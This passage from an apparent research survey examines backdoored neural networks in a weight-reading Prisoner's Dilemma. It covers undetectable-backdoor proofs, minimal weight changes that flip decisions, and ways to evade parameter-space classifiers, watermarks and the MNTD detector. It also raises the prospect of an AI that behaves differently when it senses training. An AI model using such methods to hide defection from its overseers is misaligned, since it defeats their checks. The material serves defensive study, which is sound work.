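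The white-box backdoors have a practical weakness because the same secret change activates them on every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can repeat it. A victim with good records could expose the backdoor after a single match, and the attacker would then have to build a new network with a new key. Signature backdoors avoid this, because seeing old signatures does not help anyone forge a new one.

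### Why a better reader does not help

The proof of the white-box result is a *reduction*, which turns any successful reader into a method for solving the hard problem. Suppose a reader accepts 90% of honest random feature networks but only 80% of backdoored ones. Its owner receives a batch of numbers that is equally likely to be pure noise or noise with a hidden pattern. The owner trains a network in the usual way, using these numbers as the random features, and runs the reader on it. The network is honest if the numbers were pure noise and backdoored if they contained the pattern.

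The owner guesses "noise" if the reader accepts and "pattern" if it rejects. The guess is right 90% of the time for noise and 20% of the time for patterns, or 55% overall. Cryptographers believe no efficient method can do noticeably better than 50%. In the lattice version, a method that did could also be used to find short steps in any lattice. So either no such reader exists, or a problem cryptographers have studied intensively is much easier than they think.

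This argument applies to any efficient reader, however it works. That includes a learned reader, even counting its training, and a language model that analyses weights with code. Even if the developer knows the full attack and trains the reader on a million backdoored shadow models, each with its own key, the reader will do no better than guessing on a network with a new key. Making random choices during play doesn't help, nor does keeping the reader secret, because the attacker doesn't need a copy of it.

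The guarantee describes what happens as networks grow but does not specify a size at which detection becomes infeasible. A brute-force search for the hidden pattern might succeed on very small networks.

### Which networks the proofs cover

Few networks in use today resemble the ones in the white-box proofs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, so that the observer knows what an honest network looks like. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a pre-trained network. It also notes that the proofs don't address how a planted signal would pass through several layers.

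*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) closes some of these gaps. It covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Even an observer with unlimited computing time then has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a compression of 100 to 1, that is about 0.1. The guarantee holds against stronger observers than the 2022 one, but the advantage it allows could matter to a player deciding whether to plant a backdoor.

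The key in this construction lets its holder turn any input into a very different one that produces nearly the same output, rather than flipping the output. In the dilemma, that would be most useful to whoever trained the *reader*, who could add the secret pattern to an accepted network's weights and get quite different weights with nearly the same score. The theorem does not guarantee that the new weights would defect, but if they did, they would be a weight-space adversarial example, so players who rely on a public reader should care who trained it.

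Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the planted one. The key therefore gives its holder little advantage, although a reader still cannot tell the backdoored networks from the clean ones.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe another extension, by Kalavasis and colleagues, that covers a wider class of networks and language models. It relies on *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and in this result even the honest networks must contain obfuscated programs. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that some backdoors are undetectable in modern networks trained from end to end, and they support this with experiments on image classifiers. They also discuss a proof by Choudhary and colleagues for pre-trained classifiers.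 They object that it compares the backdoored network with a version of the original to which the attacker has added noise, and that no ordinary training run would produce that version.

Another limit is that the 2022 proofs assume the key holder can alter the network's input. In the simplest version of the dilemma, an opponent's only input is the weights of the player it faces, and the attacker doesn't write those. The attacker would need another way to influence the input, such as the match instructions, a player's name, or a published base model that the victim has fine-tuned. A host who fixes everything in the input except the two players' weights would remove the easiest of these.

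### Verifying how a network was trained

The white-box attacks of 2022 and the attack of Bogdanov and colleagues tamper only with the random numbers used in training, so verifying those numbers would block them all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of which is honest, can generate them together. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such cryptographic proofs exist, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training.

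Verification suits a client who has chosen the algorithm and the data and is only renting computing power. It is much harder when the trainer also provides the expertise, because the verifier has no agreed procedure to check. Players in the dilemma usually have no such agreement, since each designs its own agent. A developer could draw its random numbers honestly and still teach the network a backdoor trigger through the training data, although such backdoors often leave traces in the weights.

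Two players could instead agree on a complete training recipe in advance. Each agent would cooperate only with networks that come with a proof that their developer followed the recipe. This works like CliqueBot, except that it compares recipes rather than finished programs, so two agents with different weights can still cooperate. Neither agent needs to read the other's weights. But the scheme excludes everyone who trained an agent any other way, and the proof won't reveal whether the recipe itself tends to produce defectors.

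### How small a change can be

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) calculate how little a backdoor can change a network's weights, which affects whether a reader could notice it. Given one or more inputs and a desired change in the output, they find the smallest change to a single layer's weights that produces that output change. Its size depends on how much the layer's own output must change and on the values the layer receives from earlier layers.

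The final layer gives the simplest case. Suppose the network's score for cooperating exceeds its score for defecting by γ on some input, and *z* is the list of values entering the final layer. The smallest change that brings the two scores level has size

γ / (√2 ‖z‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of *z*, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights. With γ = 2 and 100 units that each have the value 1, the size is 0.14, and each of the 200 final weights moves by 0.01. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only 0.0001. Anything slightly larger flips the decision. In a wide network, the change to each weight can therefore be tiny.

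Such a change would also affect other inputs, whereas a backdoor should leave ordinary behaviour alone. The theorem also covers the case of one trigger and one ordinary input whose output must stay the same. Its formula implies that the smallest change grows by a factor of 1/sin φ, where φ is the angle between the two lists of values that enter the layer. The factor is 1 at 90 degrees and nearly 10 at 6 degrees, so hiding a trigger that closely resembles ordinary inputs requires a larger change than hiding one that the network already represents very differently.

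The exact formula assumes that the later layers are reversible near the input. Where they are not, as with ReLU units, it gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that flips the decision. For changes spread over several layers, Evans and Tanner prove that any change that flips the decision on that input must have a size of at least γ divided by the product of √2 and the fastest rate at which the scores can respond to the weights.

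These theorems concern outputs on given inputs, so they don't show whether a reader would notice a change. A reader usually has no original to compare with. The lower limit is useful, however, if both players know a public network that cooperates. A reader could then accept any submission whose weights differ from the public network's by less than the limit, because the submission must make the same decision on that input. This reader would be a CliqueBot with a little tolerance, which might allow for rounding but not for separate training runs.

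Evans and Tanner apply their results to backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network, and they derive compression levels below which such a backdoor cannot activate. In the dilemma, the trigger could then be a change the host makes to the weights rather than anything unusual in the input. If a host compresses agents to save computing time, readers should examine the compressed versions.

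Small weight changes can have large effects, which also weakens a defence that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed. The defence adds random noise to the input many times and averages the outputs, so that a slight alteration can no longer flip the result. This preserves accuracy only if the correct answer changes smoothly with the input, and it fails if the attacker can make larger alterations than the noise covers. When the input is another network's weights, a change of 0.0001 per weight could turn a cooperator into a defector and so change the correct response. Averaging would blur the difference that the agent needs to detect.

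### Cleaning both networks before play

A trusted mediator might try to remove any backdoors from the players' networks before the match by training each network a little further. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because a trainer can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it behaves exactly as before and gradient descent never changes it. They left open whether their white-box backdoors can also survive further training.

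*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a more reliable method, which removes backdoors without detecting them. The researchers compare it to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. To find the answer for a given input, the procedure, called a *mitigator*, runs the suspect network on other inputs and works out the answer from the results. It never gives the network the original input.

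The method is easiest to follow when the correct output is a linear function of the input. Suppose the suspect network is nearly right on most inputs but may be badly wrong on some that the attacker chose. To estimate the correct output for an input *x*, the mitigator picks two random points on a line through *x*. Each point, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input, so the network is probably nearly right on both. Two values determine a linear function along a line, so the mitigator can use the network's outputs at these points to calculate the value at *x*. It repeats this with new points and takes the median. A trigger in *x* has no effect, because the network never receives *x*.

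The number of questions does not depend on how many numbers make up the input, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as the input grows. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes small decision trees, they give a mitigator that outputs an entire clean model. Their definition of security requires the cleaned result to be "essentially the same" whatever the attacker submitted, as long as the submission was accurate on average, which the mitigator can check with a few random examples.

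The correct function must have a known structure, and the attacker must have no influence over it. For functions with no structure, cleaning takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. The linear method also magnifies small errors. With an input of *n* numbers, a submission must be within δ/(20n) of the correct value on most inputs for the cleaned answer to be within δ. If an agent took one of Crayton's 1,218-weight networks as input and its correct probability of cooperating were linear in those weights, the submission would have to be accurate to about 0.000004 for the cleaned probability to be accurate to 0.1. The correct response to a network is also unlikely to be linear in its weights.

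Even if a suitable mitigator existed for the dilemma, it would need a rule for which rivals deserve cooperation. The players would have to agree on that rule beforehand, perhaps "cooperate with every conditional cooperator". A network that always defects would then fail the accuracy check, while a backdoored network would pass and lose its backdoor.

Cleaning would also erase differences between honest networks, because it gives every developer practically the same standard agent back. A developer who had built a more cautious agent, or one that handles unusual rivals better than the standard does, would lose those differences. Reading weights would then serve little purpose, since each player would already know what it faced. A mediator with the power to replace both networks could also make both players cooperate. Cleaning is a strong defence against hidden triggers, but it works by replacing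 the players' judgement with the mediator's.

### Judging a single defection

A less intrusive monitor could leave the networks alone and examine only the action taken in the match. If cooperation were always correct, the monitor would only need to run the opponent on the actual match input and check whether it defects. But a conditional cooperator should defect against some rivals, so the monitor must also determine whether a defection is a fair response to an untrustworthy rival or the result of a trigger.

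Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoor detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must work out which.

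With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always succeeds if ε is much smaller than one divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender collects small random samples of the suspect function's behaviour, learns a new function from each, and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the input in question. The samples rarely include any input on which the suspect function and the original disagree, so the vote usually matches the original. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so for a network with a million weights, this defence requires that the backdoor affect far fewer than one input in a million. A long secret phrase would be much rarer than that among ordinary inputs,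 so the defence could in principle catch it.

The general version of this defence is impractical because it takes exponentially long to compute. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for logical circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network. The networks that defeat such defences are artificial, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

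Some defences don't use learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a backdoor that affects very few of them must sit at the end of an unusually long series, so the defender only needs to count the questions. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like this one, it examines how a function reached its answer, and they have few other examples.

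All the positive results require a randomly chosen trigger. If the attacker could choose it, the original and the backdoored function could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which one had been altered. An attacker in the dilemma does choose the trigger, so these defences may not carry over. The impossibility result still applies, because choosing the trigger only makes the attacker stronger.

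Christiano and colleagues were mainly interested in backdoors that arise without anyone planting them. An AI system might learn to cooperate only when it notices signs that it is in training. They doubt that defences based on learning would help, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They see more promise in using records of how the system was trained. In their impossibility proof, a defender who had the key used to build the backdoored function could easily spot the trigger. A rival who receives only an agent's finished weights lacks the training records that its developer has.

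## Experiments on classifiers that take network weights as input

The cryptographic proofs apply to few of the networks people train, so they give little evidence of how hard it is to deceive an ordinary reader. Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) attacked such readers directly in *Adversarial Robustness in Parameter-Space Classifiers*, and they knew of no earlier study of these classifiers' robustness. The readers classified images and 3D shapes, so applying the results to players is an extrapolation. In the first version of the paper, the researchers called the classifiers inherently robust, but much of that robustness disappeared under the stronger attacks they added in a 2026 revision.

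### Images stored as networks

An *implicit neural representation* is a small network that stores a single image. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs the colour at that position. Training the network until its outputs match the image's pixels is called *fitting*. Running the fitted network at every position redraws the image. A classifier can take the network's fitted parameters as input instead of the pixels. According to the review *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), one attraction of this representation is that it doesn't depend on the image's resolution.

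Shor and colleagues used two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), each with ten classes. All images in a collection share one set of network weights, and each image has its own list of 512 numbers that sets the network's biases, the constants added inside each layer. Giving every image separate weights would have made the classifier's input very long. Ten steps of gradient descent fit the 512 numbers to a new image, and a small ordinary network then classifies the list. The classifier's input is therefore a compact summary of how one network differs from others in the same collection, which is simpler than the full weights of an unfamiliar agent.

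### An attack that has to survive fitting

The attacker can alter the image but cannot set the 512 numbers directly. Let *x* be the image, δ the alteration, R the fitting procedure and M the classifier. The attacker tries to find the δ that maximises

d(M(R(x + δ)), M(R(x))), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ B,

where d measures how far the classifier's output moves. For images, the bound means that no pixel may change by more than B, which Shor and colleagues set at 4, 8, 16 or 32 parts in 256 of the brightness range. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and knows how the fitting works. But any alteration has to pass through the fitting, which tries to reproduce the image and takes no account of the classifier.

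Most of the attacks use *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker computes which direction to move each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step, and brings any pixel whose change exceeds the bound back within it. Here the computation has to go back through the classifier and then through every fitting step. Shor and colleagues tried this in full and in two less demanding forms. One starts from the unaltered image's representation and runs only five fitting steps, while the other runs all ten but traces gradients through five at a time. A fourth attack skips the individual steps and calculates how the best-fitting representation would shift if the image changed. This is approximate because ten steps don't reach the best fit. The fifth, ICOP, changes the numbers in the representation directly.

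The researchers also ran Auto-Attack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack.

| Largest change per pixel | MNIST, strongest of the five attacks | MNIST, Auto-Attack | Fashion-MNIST, strongest of the five attacks | Fashion-MNIST, Auto-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
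| 4/256 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 0.770 | 0.808 |
| 8/256 | 0.906 | 0.948 | 0.640 | 0.645 |
| 16/256 | 0.821 | 0.902 | 0.438 | 0.351 |
| 32/256 | 0.698 | 0.440 | 0.341 | 0.050 |

Shor and colleagues' attacks beat Auto-Attack in five of the eight cases, though the researchers write that their attacks won at almost all bounds. At the largest bound, Auto-Attack lowered accuracy far more, leaving the Fashion-MNIST classifier at 0.05.

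For comparison, the researchers trained two vision transformers and two convolutional networks as ordinary image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. The classifiers that read parameters kept much more of their accuracy, especially when the perturbation bound was small. On MNIST, the researchers cite a typical loss of about 60 percentage points for undefended image classifiers under similar attacks, while their own attacks lowered the parameter reader's accuracy by at most 28. This comparison favours the parameter readers because PGD depends on informative gradients, which ordinary classifiers supply.

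The 3D experiments used ModelNet10, a collection of furniture and similar objects, converted into grids of 15 × 15 × 15 cells, each full or empty. The attacks flip cells from one state to the other. Without an attack, the parameter reader was right 73.4% of the time. Flipping 10 of the 3,375 cells reduced this to 66% under the strongest attack, and flipping 200 reduced it to 41%. An ordinary 3D classifier lost accuracy much faster. Fitting each shape took 500 steps, and tracing gradients through them all would have needed about 85 gigabytes of graphics memory, so the researchers ran neither full PGD nor Auto-Attack on this reader. Its robustness is therefore less well tested than the image readers'.

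### Obscured gradients

A classifier can survive an attack because no harmful alteration exists within the bound, or because the attacker's method fails to find one. Researchers call gradients *obfuscated* or obscured when a defence makes them useless without removing the harmful alterations. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference relied on this effect, and it describes ways around it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that a defence randomises, and gradients that shrink or explode because a computation repeatedly takes its own output as input. Fitting is one such computation.

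A simplified case, not taken from the study, shows how fitting can weaken an attack. Suppose an image is a sum of patterns, and each fitting step closes a share *r* of the gap between a pattern's strength in the image and its strength in the representation. After *n* steps from zero, the representation contains

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

of the pattern. With ten steps, a broad shape with *r* = 0.5 comes through at 99.9% of its strength and a fine speckle with *r* = 0.01 at only 9.6%. The gradient for the speckle shrinks by the same factor. In this case the small gradient is accurate, because the speckle really does have little effect. Real fitting isn't linear, though, and a gradient traced back through many steps can be tiny or misleading even when a harmful alteration exists.

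Shor and colleagues measured how much an altered image changed the values in each layer and found signs of filtering. The differences grew during fitting, then fell almost to zero at the classifier's input. The researchers suggest that fitting captures the overall image first and never reaches the fine noise. Full PGD was also weaker than the two versions that use less compute in nearly every test on images, though it should be stronger if its gradients are informative. The researchers attribute this to vanishing gradients.

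*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) says that a strong sign of obscured gradients is black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail. Auto-Attack's results at the largest bound fit this pattern, since the suite includes a black-box random search. BPDA, an adaptive attack, is a more direct test. It runs the real fitting forwards but computes gradients as if the fitting left its input unchanged. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to between 0.076 and 0.095 on MNIST and to about 0.16 on Fashion-MNIST. Always naming the same class would score about 0.1 on either dataset. Shor and colleagues concluded that harmful alterations exist and that the fitting mostly hides them from gradient-based attacks.

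The exact BPDA figures need replication because they hardly depend on the bound. On MNIST, when pixels could change by at most 4/256, accuracy was 0.095 under BPDA and 0.968 under Auto-Attack. An MNIST image also has 784 pixels while its representation has 512 numbers, so treating the representation as an unchanged copy of the image requires some way of matching them, which the description of the attack doesn't give. But Auto-Attack's success at the largest bound also suggests that the classifiers are vulnerable.

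Obscured gradients still slow an attacker down. Auto-Attack took 427 seconds per image on an older graphics card, about 40 times as long as one of the study's own attacks. That may discourage someone who wants to alter thousands of images, but seven minutes is a short wait for a player who needs only one crafted opponent. The owner of a reader also can't easily rule out obscured gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that a widely used list of five warning signs misses some cases.

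Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers*, attacked five other classifiers of fitted networks. The fitting takes about 5,000 steps, far too many to trace gradients through, so they trained a *surrogate*, a network that predicts the fitted weights directly from the image, and ran PGD through that instead. When the surrogate also replaced the fitting in the test, the best MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 0%, and no classifier of colour photographs scored above 0.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, two of the five scored between 10% and 16%, and the others below 1%.

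The attack was much weaker when Kim and colleagues fitted real networks to the same altered images. Accuracy on MNIST was then 21.6% to 73.8%, depending on the classifier. Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 58.9% to 75.7%, compared with 70.7% to 84.5% without an attack. Fitting therefore seems to remove part of an attack and not just hide it, although an attack designed against the real fitting might do better. *Adversarial Robustness of Implicit Neural Representation-Based Classifiers* also reports in its summary that the same weakness appeared with 3D shapes and that existing defences helped little.

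### Players who choose their own weights

In the dilemma, the reader receives the same list of weights that a player submits. Without a fitting step, there is no filtering and the gradients are not obscured, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the reader's verdict with one ordinary backward pass.

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) describes networks that take the parameters of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses actions, and predict how much reward the agent will earn. Researchers use the gradient of this prediction to change the parameters so that the predicted reward rises. They do this to improve the policy, but the same calculation would raise a weight-reading network's estimate of how cooperative another network is, whether or not that other network became more cooperative.

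The fitting also can't be kept secret from a player who hands over finished weights, because that player chose the starting point and everything that followed. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, tested a defence that relies on this secrecy. They fitted a small network to each image from a secret random starting point, and gave a classifier the values from the network's middle layer instead of its weights. Attackers who didn't know the starting point had more difficulty fooling the classifier, even when they knew everything else.

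The surrogate experiment is therefore closer to the dilemma than the experiments with real fitting. The classifier received weights that no fitting procedure had filtered, and Kim and colleagues report that these weights still reproduced the altered image faithfully. Each set of weights thus encoded nearly the original image but led the classifier to a wrong answer, which makes it a weight-space adversarial example. The attack worked even though four of the five classifiers were of the newer kind that takes account of neuron order. However, the researchers trained their surrogates partly on the classification task, so the weights these produce may be easier to attack than weights from normal training.

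Of the attacks by Shor and colleagues, only ICOP operated on the representation itself, and it almost completely failed on images. At the largest bound, it reduced accuracy from 0.976 to 0.957 on MNIST and from 0.891 to 0.848 on Fashion-MNIST. There are reasons to doubt that this apparent robustness of weight-reading classifiers carries over to other settings.

ICOP had to keep the redrawn image within the same pixel bound as the other attacks. After each step that increased the classifier's error, it made small corrections until the image met the bound again. It also removed from each step the part that would change the image most directly. Shor and colleagues blame ICOP's failure on this makeshift way of enforcing the bound. They also state in the appendix that all attacks on images used ten fitting steps per alteration. If ICOP's result was also refitted at the end, the fitting filtered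 this attack too, so the attack wasn't a clean test of freely chosen weights.

Preserving an image is also an unusually demanding condition. In *Enhancing Robustness of Implicit Neural Representations Against Weight Perturbations* (2025), random noise of only 1% of the weights' values badly blurred the stored images, though noise of that size usually has almost no effect on a network that classifies images. A rough explanation is that keeping 784 pixels exactly the same places 784 conditions on 512 numbers, which usually leaves no way to change those numbers. The attacker therefore has to rely on the pixel changes that the bound allows.

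A defector can change its weights much more freely. Crayton's game-playing networks have 1,218 weights, and each makes ten decisions in a ten-round match. For small changes, keeping the probability of defecting the same in all ten decisions imposes ten constraints on the weights, which leaves at least 1,208 independent directions in which they can change. Most of these directions will alter what the network would do in situations that never arise in the match, but that doesn't matter to an attacker. The exact probabilities can also change, as long as the network still defects in every round.

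The 3D results fit this explanation. Each cell is either full or empty, so small changes in the network's output can disappear when the output is rounded. With 80 or more flipped cells, ICOP was the most effective attack tested on the 3D reader. With 200, it reduced accuracy to 41%, compared with 57.6% for the next best attack. Actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma are also binary, so they are closer to full or empty cells than to shades of grey.

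### Bounding a change to an opponent's weights

Limits on pixel changes are useful because they roughly preserve what a person sees in an image. If no pixel changes by more than a few shades, a person will still recognise the same shirt, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Limits on weight changes are not useful in this way, because the distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide to whether the networks behave alike.

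Large changes to a network's weights may leave the function it computes unchanged. *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting* (2023) lists the standard examples. One is reordering neurons. Another is multiplying the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c*. If an incoming and an outgoing weight are both 1 and *c* is 1,000, they become 1,000 and 0.001. A third, in networks where negating a neuron's input negates its output, is flipping the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights.

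Separately trained networks also show, on a larger scale, that very different weights can produce similar behavior. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 networks trained on one problem in number theory. Their weights differed widely, but pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), three networks started with very different weights and moved further apart during training, while their outputs developed in similar ways.

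Small weight changes can reverse a network's decision, as Evans and Tanner's calculations showed for wide networks. A loose limit on weight changes would therefore allow networks that behave quite differently, while a strict limit would exclude crafted opponents that defect exactly as before.

Changes that preserve behaviour have already defeated simpler checks on weights. Some companies hide an ownership mark, called a *watermark*, in a network's weights. Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, report that reordering neurons easily invalidates these marks, and they restore the marks by returning the neurons to their original order. *MeMark* (2026) tested a watermark for networks whose units communicate in pulses. After reordering, a direct check misread 43.8% of the mark's bits, compared with about half for guessing.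 Recovering the units' original positions by matching units that responded alike reduced the error rate to 3.1% or less, even when the researchers had also trained and pruned the network.

They then copied every unit and split its outgoing weights between the two copies. This doubled the network's width and left its output numerically the same, but the direct check got 56.2% of the bits wrong. The result adds widening to the changes an attacker can make without altering behaviour. It isn't about readers in the dilemma, because a watermark check looks for a known mark and doesn't predict behaviour.

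A better constraint would apply to behaviour. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) studies a measure that compares two networks' outputs, rather than their weights, over a chosen distribution of inputs. The choice of inputs is crucial because an average over many inputs can hide an opponent's backdoor. Anyone testing a reader would have to measure the opponent's behaviour on the match inputs separately from its behaviour under examination.

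For a plain defector, even this is more than the attacker needs, because a crafted opponent doesn't have to resemble any particular network. What matters to the attacker is the payoff. Let D(*w*) be the probability that a network with weights *w* defects in the match, and A(*w*) the probability that the reader accepts it. From the payoff table, the attacker earns

D(w) + G·A(w),

and can search for the weights that maximise this sum with no bound on *w*. With G = 3, a network that always defects but passes the reader only 20% of the time earns 1.6. If the search finds weights that pass 90% of the time and defect 95% of the time, the attacker earns 3.65, compared with 2.8 for an honest conditional cooperator that also passes 90% of the time.

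A reader, meaning a network that takes another network's weights as input, is harder to test than an image classifier. Testers of image classifiers search a small region around each picture, but testers of readers would have to search among all networks that defect, including rescaled, widened and separately trained ones. They would then report the highest payoff found and the computing time used. The search should also include methods that don't use gradients, since the reader might obscure them. Neither Shor and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran such a search against a reader that judges players.

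## Experiments on networks trained to recognise backdoored networks

A reader that looks for backdoors must judge how a network would behave on inputs that nobody has tried, so its task is closer to a player's than that of a reader that classifies stored images. The main early experiment tested Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a detector that Xu and colleagues built in 2019. The experiment used small networks, and attackers have improved since, so its scores are weak evidence about today's detectors. But it tested the same reader against attackers who ignored it and attackers who had a copy of it, and the results were very different.

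### Training on a broad sample of backdoors

MNTD uses a suspect network's outputs rather than its weights. It runs the suspect on ten chosen inputs, called *queries*, and joins the outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers if the suspect sorts images into ten classes. A small two-layer network, the *meta-classifier*, turns that list into a score for how likely the suspect is to contain a backdoor. This needs only black-box access, except for text networks, where MNTD feeds its queries in after the layer that converts words into numbers.

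The meta-classifier has to learn from examples of backdoored networks, but the defender doesn't know what kind of backdoor an attacker will use. Xu and colleagues therefore gave each backdoored shadow model a different, randomly drawn backdoor, a method they call *jumbo learning*. A trigger changes an ordinary input *x* into

x′ = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx).

Here *m* is 1 in the parts of the input that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, *t* is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. With α = 0, the pattern fully replaces the original input in those parts. With α = 0.9, a white trigger (brightness 1) raises a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to only 0.55. The defender draws *m*, *t* and α at random, along with the output that the trigger should produce, and mixes the altered examples into a shadow model's training data.

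For each task, the defender trained 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models. It had only 2% of the original training data, while the attacker had 50%, so the shadow models were often much worse at their task than the networks being examined. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the shadow models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean networks. A player could therefore build a network that reads its rivals' weights without matching their resources.

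The choice of queries matters because a backdoored network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. MNTD's ten queries start as random noise. Every step from a query to the final score is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the queries and the meta-classifier together to separate the two groups of shadow models as well as possible. For handwritten digits, preparing the detector took about 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of it spent on shadow models. Checking a new network then took about three milliseconds.

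Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on networks that classify digits, photographs, spoken commands, electricity records and film reviews. Some triggers overwrote a small part of the input, and others blended a faint pattern into all of it. For each combination of task and trigger, the attacker trained 256 backdoored networks. Xu and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored network higher than a randomly chosen clean one. MNTD's AUC averaged 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

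The detector also recognised backdoors unlike those in its training sample. The AUC was 0.89 or higher for triggers with new shapes, such as a heart or a watermark, and above 0.92 for attacks that retrain a finished network instead of poisoning its original training data. This suggests that the queries detect some general side effect of backdoors rather than particular triggers. Unfamiliar architectures were harder to judge. When the detector had trained on five designs and judged a sixth, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, in a test with only 32 networks of each design. Players who build their own agents would face this harder case when reading each other's networks.

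In the dilemma, the reader would query the opponent with ten artificial lists of rival weights and record how likely the opponent was to cooperate with each. It is unknown whether this method would expose a hidden defector as it exposed backdoored image classifiers.

### An attacker with a copy of the detector

Xu and colleagues then considered an attacker who knew everything about MNTD, including the meta-classifier's weights and the ten queries. This attacker could always produce a backdoored network that the detector classified as clean. The network lost negligible accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its trigger worked almost as well as before.

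Evading MNTD probably requires so little sacrifice because the digit classifiers have about 281,000 weights, while MNTD classifies each network using only 100 numbers. A network that chooses between two actions would give MNTD only ten independent numbers, one for each query.

Xu and colleagues note that a defender could keep the detector's parameters secret, but a conditional cooperator cannot do this. Their other defence is the randomised version of MNTD.

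### Drawing the detector at random

In the randomised version, the defender draws the meta-classifier's weights from a normal distribution and keeps them fixed. The defender then uses the shadow models to tune the queries until the meta-classifier separates clean networks from backdoored ones. Each draw leads to different queries, which the attacker cannot know in advance.

To test this, the simulated attacker drew a random meta-classifier, tuned queries for it, and built backdoored networks that evaded it. Xu and colleagues then tested those networks with a different randomly drawn meta-classifier. The table gives the AUC for each task.

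| Task and trigger | Original MNTD, ordinary backdoors | Randomised MNTD, ordinary backdoors | Randomised MNTD, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, patch | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Digits, blended | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.819 |
| Photographs, patch | 0.920 | 0.970 | 0.948 |
| Photographs, blended | 0.955 | 0.844 | 0.756 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.889 |
| Spoken commands, blended | 0.998 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
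| Electricity records, patch | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Electricity records, blended | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews, added words | 0.892 | 0.968 | 0.948 |
| **Average** | **0.971** | **0.962** | **0.890** |

Randomisation does little harm to detection when the attacker ignores the detector, and it prevents the complete failure of the original MNTD under attack. Xu and colleagues write that detection even improved under attack in some cases. This is true only for photographs with a patch and for film reviews, and only when the randomised detector under attack is compared with the original MNTD facing ordinary backdoors. On all nine tasks, the randomised detector did worse under attack than it did against ordinary backdoors.

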